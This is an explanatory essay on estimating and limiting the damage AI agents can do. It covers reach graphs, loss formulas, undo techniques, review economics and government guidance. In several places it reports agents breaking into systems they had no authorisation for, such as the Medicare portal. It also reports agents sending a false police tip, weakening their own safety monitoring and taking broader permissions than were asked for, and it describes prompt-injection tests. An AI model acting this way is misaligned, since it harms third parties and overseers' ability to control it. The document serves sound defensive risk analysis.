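Damage spreads from one system to another in two main ways. Control of one system can give access to another, as when a server holds a database password. One system can also rely on another, so that the checkout fails when the database does. Engineers can draw both as arrows pointing the way the damage would travel, which produces a dependency graph. Here is a small one for the web shop:

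```
agent --> code store --[engineer approves]--> live checkout

agent --> test server --> test database

          test server --(copied password)--> live customer database

live customer database --> live checkout
live customer database --> warehouse orders
live customer database --> refunds
```

To find the agent's reach, mark every system that the agent's arrows lead to, then every system that those systems' arrows lead to, and continue until nothing new appears. In symbols, if $a \to^{*} v$ means that some chain of arrows leads from $a$ to $v$, the reach of an agent $a$ is

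$$R(a) = \{v : a \to^{*} v\}.$$

Without the copied password or the engineer's approval, the agent can reach three systems: the code store, the test server and the test database. With the password, it can reach seven, including the live checkout, which it can then break without any engineer's approval.

It makes sense to do the count twice for each approval gate. The count with the gate closed covers what the agent can damage alone, and the count with it open covers what the agent can damage if the engineer approves something carelessly.

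Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj apply the same idea to groups of agents. In their graph, arrows run from each agent to the agents that depend on it, and the blast radius of a failure is every agent downstream. In their simulation of 17 agents, the system responded to one failure by blocking exactly the six agents downstream of it, while the other ten stayed in service. They prove that the blocking will always match the graph in this way, but if the graph is missing an arrow, the system will leave an affected agent running.

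A graph can also mislead by including too much. If every service at a company logs in through the same system, almost everything is reachable from almost everything else, so counting reachable systems won't distinguish a dangerous agent from a harmless one. It helps to label each arrow with the kind of access it represents, because being able to read a product catalogue matters much less than being able to change prices.

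### What the agent could find or receive

Agents gain new ways to act while they work. A user may paste a password into the conversation, or share a whole folder when the agent needs only one file. An attacker may supply instructions through a prompt injection.

Agents also discover for themselves what they can do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour the company noticed in its own models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used free public link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-fetching tool. A list of granted permissions would not have predicted any of these behaviours.

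A security engineer cannot list every such possibility, but can list the places where an agent can look, such as folders, internal networks and the public internet. The engineer can then ask what a skilled intruder would find in each place.

The engineer should also check that the supposed boundaries exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anyone estimating the blast radius from the test's description would have wrongly assumed that the agent couldn't reach outside systems. Trying to open a public web page from the test environment would have revealed the error in a few seconds.

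### Putting a loss on the outcome

The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact as the "maximum plausible harm in one adverse scenario", given the autonomy and permissions that the organisation has granted. "Plausible" is vague, but a workable test is whether someone can trace the outcome along arrows already on the graph. The Alliance then multiplies impact by three other factors to get a composite score.

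At the web shop, for example, an attacker could hide instructions in a customer complaint, and the agent could follow them, use the copied password and corrupt the live customer database. If the shop takes $4,000 an hour and needs six hours to restore the database, the loss is $24,000 in sales, plus staff time and any losses to customers. If the agent can also reach the backups, the loss could approach the value of the whole business. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the shop can undo the damage.

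Some harms, such as the exposure of someone's medical history, can't sensibly be given a dollar value. For these, it is more honest to use a broad band like "serious harm to many people" than to invent a figure.

A **worst-case estimate** gives the loss if things go badly, while an **expected loss** weights each possible loss by its probability. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and overpays one in 200 of them by $20. Its expected loss from overpayments is $1,000 a month. That figure helps a manager decide whether the agent is worth running, but it is little help in deciding whether the agent should pay refunds without approval, because rare disasters barely show up in ordinary records.

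The probability of a rare disaster is also very hard to measure. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without one, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. If a disaster would cost $5 million, the expected loss could then be as high as $15,000 per task. This calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, which is a bad assumption when someone is attacking the agent. The worst case is therefore a better basis than estimated probability for deciding what an agent may do alone.

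### Running losses

Often an agent makes the same mistake repeatedly until something stops it. A simple estimate of the loss is

$$\text{running loss} = \text{actions per minute} \times \text{minutes until stopped} \times \text{loss per action}.$$

Suppose a refund agent starts sending $50 to customers who are owed nothing. It makes 20 payments a minute, and someone stops it after 15 minutes. The loss is 20 × 15 × $50 = $15,000. If a cap in the payment system instead stops the agent after ten payments, which takes 30 seconds, the loss is 10 × $50 = $500.

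More importantly, the capped figure doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake. If the mistake begins in the evening and nobody looks for ten hours, the loss is $600,000 without the cap and still $500 with it. But the cap also stops legitimate work after ten payments, until someone lifts it.

This is a worst-case formula because it treats every action as wrong. If only 1% of the 300 payments were wrong, the loss would be $150.

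The formula also assumes that each action does the same amount of damage, which is often false. The agent that deleted a company's production database took nine seconds, so multiplying by minutes would have done little to help the company estimate the damage. In financial markets, one bad trade can make the next one more expensive. Damage can also keep spreading after the agent stops if other systems have already copied its errors.

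**Sequences of harmless actions.** *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Repetition is the simplest example. A company might let its agent pay any refund under $50 because each one is trivial, but a thousand refunds of $40 add up to $40,000.

Risks that come from combining tools are harder to spot. The web shop's agent could leak customers' addresses by combining two entries in its table, the complaints tool and the command line. One way to find such combinations is to pair each source of sensitive data on the list with each way of sending data out. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nesting several limits, from a sandbox around the program to a cap on total spending, so that an outer limit can still stop a sequence of steps that each passed the inner checks.

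### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed, then moved on to the Medicare statistics website.

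OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through its public interface, "without a private account or password". The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or deleted any data.

The first three steps of the estimate would have missed this because the agent held no credential for the portal, and no diagram of OpenAI's systems would have shown a connection to an Australian government server. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had no authorisation for this access.

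The fourth step would have done better, though only in a general way, because nobody could have named this particular portal in advance. Information Age reports that the agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it could evidently contact public websites. Someone who knew both facts could have listed "any public server with a flaw the agent can exploit" as part of the agent's reach. That entry is vague, but it is a strong reason to restrict the agent's internet access before starting the test.

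The case also suggests that blast radius can depend on an agent's skill as well as its permissions and monitoring, though not on how careful it is. If two agents have identical tools, the one that can find and exploit a flaw in a server has the greater reach. An estimate can therefore become too low when a company switches to a stronger model, even if the permissions stay the same.

The loss was also hard to estimate afterwards. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, asked officials how much staff time and outside help the response had required, and none of them could say. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had to do much of the response work, although it had no part in deciding to run the agent. If OpenAI had counted only its own possible losses beforehand, it would have left that work out.

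By Stone's count, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to report it. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, five days after the email arrived.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to the American broadcaster ABC News, in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was the police department's site for unsolved murders, where the model filled in the form and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

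The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Sending a murder tip and signing up for a newsletter would be the same entry on a list of permissions, so the list also needs to include where a form goes. Because the pages were selected at random, the worst plausible destination could be almost any form on the public internet. If someone had asked about the worst case at the start, they would probably have thought of emergency services or the police.

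A spam filter outside Anthropic's control flagged the tip on the department's website, so homicide investigators never received it. This fits Anthropic's statement that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. The blast radius was larger than the actual harm, because the tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person if it had reached them.

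Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. The running-loss formula is a poor fit for this case because the agent acted only once. A cap of ten submissions would have made no difference, and the agent had finished long before anyone could have stopped it. But the false statement could have kept misleading people until someone corrected it. An estimate should therefore include both how long the agent could keep acting and how long the effects could last before someone who can correct them finds out.

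Slow detection also weakens caps that reset. Suppose the refund agent's cap allowed ten payments an hour instead of ten in total. If the agent wrongly paid out $50 ten times an hour and nobody noticed for 72 days, the loss would be $864,000.

Detection can be slow even when a company is searching. In its review of the security-test incidents, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what its models did, and found three break-ins. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and when the company examined them in August, it found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as severe. A company that hasn't measured its own detection time has little basis for entering 15 minutes into the formula. It could get a better figure by staging a harmless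 fake incident and timing how long its staff take to notice.

### How accurate the estimates are

Testing an estimate means comparing a prediction with what then happens. The simulation by Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj doesn't do this, because they specified the graph themselves and already knew every arrow in it. The code-reading exercise by Cihon and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about accuracy, since the scorers agreed least about what actions each application could take. Scorers who disagree can't all be right, so one person's reading of the code deserves limited trust, though agreement wouldn't prove a reading accurate either.

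Incidents such as the Medicare breach can show that an estimation method misses something important, but not how often it does, because nobody has a complete list of the incidents or of the estimates that turned out to be right.

An organisation can measure the accuracy of its estimates on a small scale. The engineer who made the estimate lists every system the agent can reach, and a tester then uses the agent's credentials to try to reach more. At the web shop, an engineer working from the official diagram would list three systems and the tester would reach seven. The engineer's three would all be correct, but they would be only 43% of what the agent could reach. Missing a system is more dangerous than wrongly listing one, because a wrong listing adds an unnecessary approval step, while a missed system leaves the agent free to do damage that nobody has considered.

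The tester has to work on the real test server, because a fresh copy built from the official diagram would not contain the forgotten password. The tester should take care not to damage any live systems that the server may give access to.

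## Which actions can be undone

The $24,000 estimate for the web shop's corrupted database assumed that the shop could restore the data. This is an assumption about reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo an action's effects in practice, how much that costs, and how long it takes.

### Operation, consequences and time

Under the strictest definition, an action is reversible if a second action exactly cancels it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, write this for agents as

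$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id},$$

which means that carrying out action $a$ and then its inverse $a^{-1}$ leaves the outside world as it was. Setting a flag and then unsetting it meets this definition. They call an action compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action leads to an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or it would cost too much.

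The formula leaves open how much of the outside world to count, and people use "undo" for three different things:

- Undoing the operation puts the changed file, record or setting back.
- Undoing the consequences also reverses what people and other systems did because of the change.
- Undoing in time means acting before the chance to undo expires or the harm becomes permanent.

An undo button usually restores an earlier state without reversing the effects the action has already had elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, since "reverting a local file does not retract a release".

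*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first requirement.

### Five test cases

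| Action | Undoing the operation | Undoing the consequences | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Restore the file | Usually little to undo, unless someone needed the file meanwhile | Until the backup expires |
| Sending an email | Delete the stored copy, if the mail system allows it | Send a correction, which the recipient may or may not read | Until the recipient reads it |
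| Leaking a password | Remove it from the page or file | Change it, which stops further logins but doesn't recover copied data | Until someone uses it |
| Publishing a software package | Withdraw it | Ask everyone who copied it to delete it | Often seconds |
| Making a payment that has settled | None | Ask the recipient to send the money back | Before settlement |

The deleted file is the only clear case of a reversible action here.

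Researchers disagree most about email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Safin and Balta describe an agent that emails incoming documents to the responsible office. They rate this step as reversible and note that recipients provide a natural check on errors. That rating is reasonable if a receipt goes to the wrong office and someone forwards it, but much less so if the document contains a person's medical details, because the wrong reader has still read them. An email is best treated as compensable when the danger is a mistaken instruction and irreversible when the danger is disclosure.

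The official period for undoing an action can be much longer than the real one. The JavaScript package registry npm lets developers withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. They can never reuse the version number, and they can't undo the withdrawal. But npm's older post *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* says that several thousand mirrors copied each public package within two or three seconds. It advised anyone who had published a password to revoke it immediately, because npm could not force the mirrors to delete anything.

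Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible, as does *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The recipient may agree to return the money, but the payer can't reverse the payment alone. A manager at Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" feature that rolls back agents' changes to files and databases, warned in IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers are harder to undo.

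### Why approval does not make an action reversible

Safin and Balta argue that an action's reversibility depends on what the tool does and what rolling it back would involve in practice, regardless of who authorised the action. They put drafts and pending records at one level of agency, and final submissions and payments at the level above. A caseworker can amend a pending case note that an agent created, but reversing a completed filing that the agent submitted takes a formal cancellation or an appeal, even if a manager approved the filing first.

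The argument seems right, because approval can make a mistake less likely but doesn't make it easier to repair. Marking payments as reversible in a risk assessment because a person approves them confuses the likelihood of a mistake with the difficulty of repairing it.

Zhai and colleagues add that a better model or planner can't remove the burden of compensating for an action the agent has already taken. This is mainly a clarification, since it follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, it means that a company that wants mistakes to be easier to correct should ask for a booking tool with a cancel function before it asks for a smarter agent.

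A tool's name is not enough to tell whether its action can be undone, so a single label for "close tab" would be wrong in some cases. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Plain-text drafts came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and drafts in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of the three. The test set-ups differed, so the browser may not be the whole explanation.

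People also apply the labels differently. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry lists 115 of 536 agent tools as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe. These counts don't measure how often agents use the tools. Anthropic's study of tool calls classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible.

### Techniques for making actions reversible

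Engineers can often make an action reversible by changing the system that carries it out. With **delayed deletion**, the system hides the data at once and erases it later. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, treats this as the first line of defence against accidental deletion, and the hosting company Railway uses a 48-hour delay. The technique fails if the agent can also permanently erase the hidden data, or if nobody notices the deletion before the delay ends. It also doesn't protect against overwriting, such as when an agent sets every price in a shop to zero.

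**Staged changes** stay provisional until a person or program confirms them. For example, an agent might write to a draft record, which someone can discard without touching the official one. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole task. Its software lets an agent reserve a flight, a hotel and a car, but holds the confirmation email until the task is ready to be finalized. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In one test, it blocked all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones.

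Atomix can stop an email only before it is sent. If it releases two held emails and the second fails, it can't recall the first. This protection also depends on a developer having labelled the email tool as irreversible and routed every call through Atomix.

**Versioned data** lets an engineer restore an earlier copy, but doing so can erase changes other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi edited a file as an agent would, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the original. This erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged. They found a worse problem in Git, the version-control system most programmers use. When a colleague had committed a change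 after the agent, the usual command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's commit and kept the agent's.

**Compensating transactions** offset one action with another, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a charge. They suit work across several companies, where nobody can restore everyone's data at once. But the cancellation may carry a fee or fail, and outsiders may have acted on the booking in the meantime. The agent also needs to know whether the original action went through, since refunding a charge that never happened creates a second error.

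The last resort is a **backup that the agent cannot reach**, which requires separate credentials. The company that lost its database in nine seconds lacked that separation. A live replica cannot replace a backup, because it copies mistaken deletions. Restoring a backup loses any work done since the last copy. In Google's example, exporting a database takes 40 minutes, so a restore could lose up to 40 minutes of data. Google has its teams practise restoring data, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

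### Undo for language-model agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting an agent act and having a person check the result afterwards. They argued that this is often easier than checking code in advance, provided the person can undo the action or knows the damage is limited.

GoEX offers two kinds of undo. With reversal, the language model writes an undo command for each action, such as deleting a Slack message it just sent. With versioning, GoEX either holds a database transaction open until the user accepts the result or saves earlier versions of files in Git. Versioning gives stronger guarantees but is slower. Reversal lets other users keep working, but the model's undo command may be wrong. GoEX tests database commands on a small mock database first, but the model also writes the mock database and could repeat the same misunderstanding there. For actions that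 can't be undone, GoEX restricts the agent's permissions, which Patil and colleagues call "blast-radius confinement".

The next year, *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used undo to help agents repair failing cloud services. The system records the starting state, lets an agent run up to 20 commands, and then checks whether a severity score based on alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity has worsened. If it has, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. The system blocks any action that has no undo, and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

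STRATUS solved 9 of 13 test problems when it could undo a failed attempt and retry. It solved three when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, and two when it could try only once. The benchmark is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that undo makes agents more effective as well as safer. The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a service worse off assumes that every undo works perfectly, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is difficult when outside systems are involved.

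Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for the undo before the agent acts. A person first records which tools reverse which others. For each proposed action, POLAR searches these records for a sequence of undo steps and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

One irreversible step makes the score zero, and POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80. In simulated customer service, average task reward improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and stronger agents often did worse. Reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the experiment is better evidence of the drawbacks of blocking actions than of the benefits.

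*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recover when a simulated service carries out a request but its confirmation never arrives. An agent that tries again may charge a customer twice. Agents completed 83.54% of tasks without the fault, but with it they recovered in only 46.72% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simple retrying duplicated an effect in 53.33% of trials. The main experiment used two small open models, though commercial models showed the same gap.

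The best remedy in *UndoBench* was an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. In the three test tasks where the service supported these keys, agents always recovered and never duplicated an effect. Keys made no difference where the service ignored them, which supports Zhai and colleagues' advice to change the tools.

Undoing an agent's actions across several systems remains largely unsolved. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that one task may change local files, a database and a web service, each of which tracks versions differently or not at all. When several agents share those systems, cancelling one agent's task must not undo another's work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

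### When the undo comes too late

Reversible actions can still do lasting harm when an agent takes many of them or when nobody notices them, so reversibility may not be enough reason to let an agent act alone.

A large number of changes can be hard to undo even if each one is easy to undo. Suppose a shop's agent enters 10,000 wrong delivery addresses. If a clerk needs a minute to correct each one, the repair takes about 167 hours, and some parcels will already have gone out. Restoring last week's database would be quicker, but it would erase every order placed since then.

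The reply to the problem of unnoticed harm is that the undo window, the period during which undo remains possible, must outlast detection. If $W$ is the length of the window, $D$ is the time until someone notices the mistake, and $S$ is the time needed to start the undo, then

$$W > D + S.$$

Many recovery windows are shorter than the time it can take to discover a mistake. In a study of 19 data recovery efforts at Google, the hardest cases involved slow corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live. A 48-hour delay would have expired long before then. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. Neither case involved deleted data, but if an agent's mistaken deletions took as long to find, a 30-day trash bin would already have permanently deleted the earliest files.

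Slow losses can also go unnoticed until the earliest ones are too old to recover. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes ten rows a minute from a database that keeps deleted rows for 30 days, and the database's owner notices on day 45. The owner can recover the last 30 days' deletions, about 432,000 rows, but not the 216,000 from the first 15 days.

Meeting the window condition doesn't repair harm that happens before the action is undone. If an agent makes a private folder public, the owner can make it private again at any time, but someone may have copied the contents within the first hour. The window condition works best for damage that stays in one place, such as a corrupted record. For damage that spreads or accumulates, a cap on the number of actions, like the one on the refund agent, helps more than a longer window.

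A company can't always lengthen the window, because old copies take up storage and privacy rules may require the company to destroy data within a reasonable time after a customer deletes it. It can instead try to detect mistakes sooner, which Google does partly by checking stored data regularly for errors. At the web shop, a nightly count of customer records would quickly reveal 14,400 missing rows, but not 14,400 wrong addresses, because changing an address doesn't change the number of records.

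## Should autonomy depend on consequence?

An estimate of reach, severity and reversibility indicates how much a wrong action could cost. That alone doesn't show that the estimate should decide how much an agent does unsupervised. A company could go by the agent's track record instead, or require approval for everything. The argument for going by consequence runs as follows:

1. Agents will sometimes make serious mistakes, and attackers will sometimes hijack them.
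2. Limits on reach and the ability to undo actions bound the harm more firmly than an agent's good behaviour does.
3. Review costs time and money, and people have only so much attention.
4. Therefore an agent should have less freedom to act alone as the possible loss grows.

The third premise matters because if review were free and reviewers never tired, a company could have a person check every action and wouldn't need to vary an agent's autonomy.

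### Mistakes and hijacking

ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Such mistakes are well documented and rarely disputed.

The evidence on hijacking is more mixed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, planted malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In auto mode, a separate automated check, called a classifier, reviews each action in place of the user. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in this mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode.

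Zero successes in 720 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't refute the premise. The attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. If only the 72 scenarios count, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the true success rate. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a serious attacker would optimise them against the model in use.

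### Limits and good behaviour

An agent can't use a permission it lacks, however badly it has misunderstood its task. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends blocking an agent's access to a tool rather than instructing the agent not to use it.

An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another internal session, Claude queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The classifier stopped both, but in a separate test it let through 11% of dangerous commands. A credential without permission to grant administrator roles or delete training jobs would have stopped these actions every time.

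That assumes someone has set the credential up correctly. Anthropic's misconfigured security tests showed that a stated limit may not be enforced, and the Medicare intrusion showed that a skilful agent can reach systems nobody listed. Limits also don't prevent damage within them, so an agent that has to edit customer records can ruin them. The second premise is therefore true as a comparison, but good behaviour still matters.

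### A break-even rule

Suppose an action goes wrong with probability $p$, a wrong action costs $L$, a reviewer catches a share $d$ of the wrong actions, and each review costs $c$. On average, a review prevents a loss of $d \times p \times L$, so it pays when

$$d \times p \times L > c.$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, let $p$ be 0.001, $d$ be 0.8 and $c$ be $5. The break-even loss is then

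$$L = \frac{c}{d \times p} = \frac{\$5}{0.8 \times 0.001} = \$6{,}250.$$

The agent should act alone when the loss $L$ is below $6,250, and a person should check first when it is above. The web shop takes in $4,000 an hour, so a release that blocks the checkout passes the threshold after about 94 minutes. Reversibility lowers $L$. If the shop would reliably notice the fault and restore the old version within ten minutes, the loss would be about $670, and by this rule the agent could release the fix alone.

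Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 80% of errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, although they knew that someone was evaluating them.

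| Reviewer | Share caught | Break-even loss at $5 a review |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer (assumed) | 80% | $6,250 |
| Testers, on average | 13.6% | About $36,800 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% | About $100,000 |

The last two rows are somewhat unfair, because someone who clicks "approve" by reflex spends much less than $5 worth of time. But reflexive approval can also weaken the check on every serious request that follows, which the rule leaves out. Early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. If fifty trivial requests bring that down to 5%, then for a later action with $p$ = 0.001 and a possible loss of $1 million, the lost protection is worth 0.12 × 0.001 × $1 million, or $120. This is the best reason to save review for actions with large consequences, and it holds even if each click takes almost no time.

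Automated checks further raise the threshold for human review. If a classifier removes 89% of the errors first, $p$ falls to 0.00011, and the break-even loss for an attentive reviewer rises from $6,250 to about $57,000. A reviewer who clicks through requests then adds almost nothing. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed.

### Ruinous losses

The rule compares averages, which are a poor guide to a loss the company would not survive. Suppose a company worth $20 million has an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a one in ten million chance of destroying the business. An attentive review of one action prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 0.0000001 × $20 million, or $1.60. A review costs $5, so under the rule the company would skip it.

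At 365,000 actions a year, however, the company has a 3.6% chance of ruin each year and about a 31% chance over ten years. Later good outcomes can't make up for ruin, because the company would no longer exist.

Reviewing everything is also a poor option, because it would cost more than $1.8 million a year and still leave an annual risk of about 0.7%. The company would do better to remove the agent's ability to take the ruinous action. Matching autonomy to blast radius therefore needs a no-access level in addition to acting alone and asking first.

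A company's own figure for $L$ can also be too low because the company can't lose more than it is worth. Any further harm falls on customers and strangers, so $L$ has to include their losses if the rule is to protect them.

### Attackers

The rule also assumes that errors are random. Suppose an agent can take 10,000 different actions, of which 9,999 could each lose $10 and one could lose $1 million. If errors are equally likely on every action, the average loss per error is about $110, far below the threshold. But an attacker who hijacks the agent will choose the million-dollar action and try to make it look routine, so reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of attacks than of honest mistakes.

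The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every step. Anyone who rated the tool's risk by its own harmless function would have missed the danger.

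The relevant loss from an attack is the largest one the agent can cause without another check. A company can still use the break-even rule to sort ordinary errors, provided it first blocks or gates the actions an attacker would most want.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Factors affecting impact include the agent's access to sensitive data and the scope and reversibility of its actions, while those affecting likelihood include the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task.

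Autonomy is one of the causes of risk in this framework because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one following a fixed procedure. This is compatible with matching autonomy to consequence, since a company that can't reduce the possible impact can reduce the likelihood by giving the agent less freedom. But under the framework each organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so organisations may reach different answers.

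The revised version includes a case study of Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three risk tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve them with the user, subject to later audits of a sample |
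| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

Asking whether review is feasible is a good idea, since approval is worth little if the reviewer can't judge the request. The lowest tier looks too generous, though. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can read private files before anyone notices. Dayos also puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest, although granting access usually means changing a permission. IMDA doesn't explain how Dayos tells the two apart, or report how many errors the agent has made.

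### The Five Eyes guidance

The *Careful adoption* guidance comes from cyber-security agencies in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the American civilian agency among them, announced it on 1 May. The guidance is more cautious than Singapore's framework. Its introduction tells organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and it suggests they consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to an agent.

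Its conclusion differs slightly, recommending that organisations begin with low-risk tasks and expand step by step. Although the introduction reads like a permanent limit, it seems more likely to describe a starting point, because the guidance also explains how to approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents could never take them. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise advised starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope".

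Under either reading, a low-risk task can include a harmful action, as the gym booking did. The agencies partly address this by recommending that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

The agencies also want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices mature, whereas the break-even rule weighs safety directly against the cost of review. The agencies' approach makes sense for critical infrastructure and defence, which are among their main concerns, because losses there can be ruinous. Applying it to all agents, including those that do low-risk work such as tidying spreadsheets, would be expensive.

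### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that fully autonomous agents are unacceptable whatever their task, because such agents could override human control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints.

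They reach this conclusion by examining how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, change as people give up control. More autonomy brings some benefits, such as efficiency and help with a wider range of tasks, but it also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. They find "no clear benefit" in the final step to full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. Their evidence comes from earlier research, product marketing and news reports, so it shows ways harm could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

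The proposal's scope depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". The paper's table of agent levels omits it and describes the top level as a model that creates and runs new code. By that description, the web shop's agent is fully autonomous every time it tests a fix, even with an engineer guarding production, and the proposal would rule out much ordinary, low-stakes programming.

With the phrase included, the proposal is close to the argument from consequence. If no constraint can hold an agent, its reach has no fixed limit, so nobody can limit the loss it might cause. The paper's main historical example also depends on the stakes. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Human judgement was essential because without it the error could have led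 to nuclear war. The same fault in a system that counts parked cars would hardly justify keeping a person on duty.

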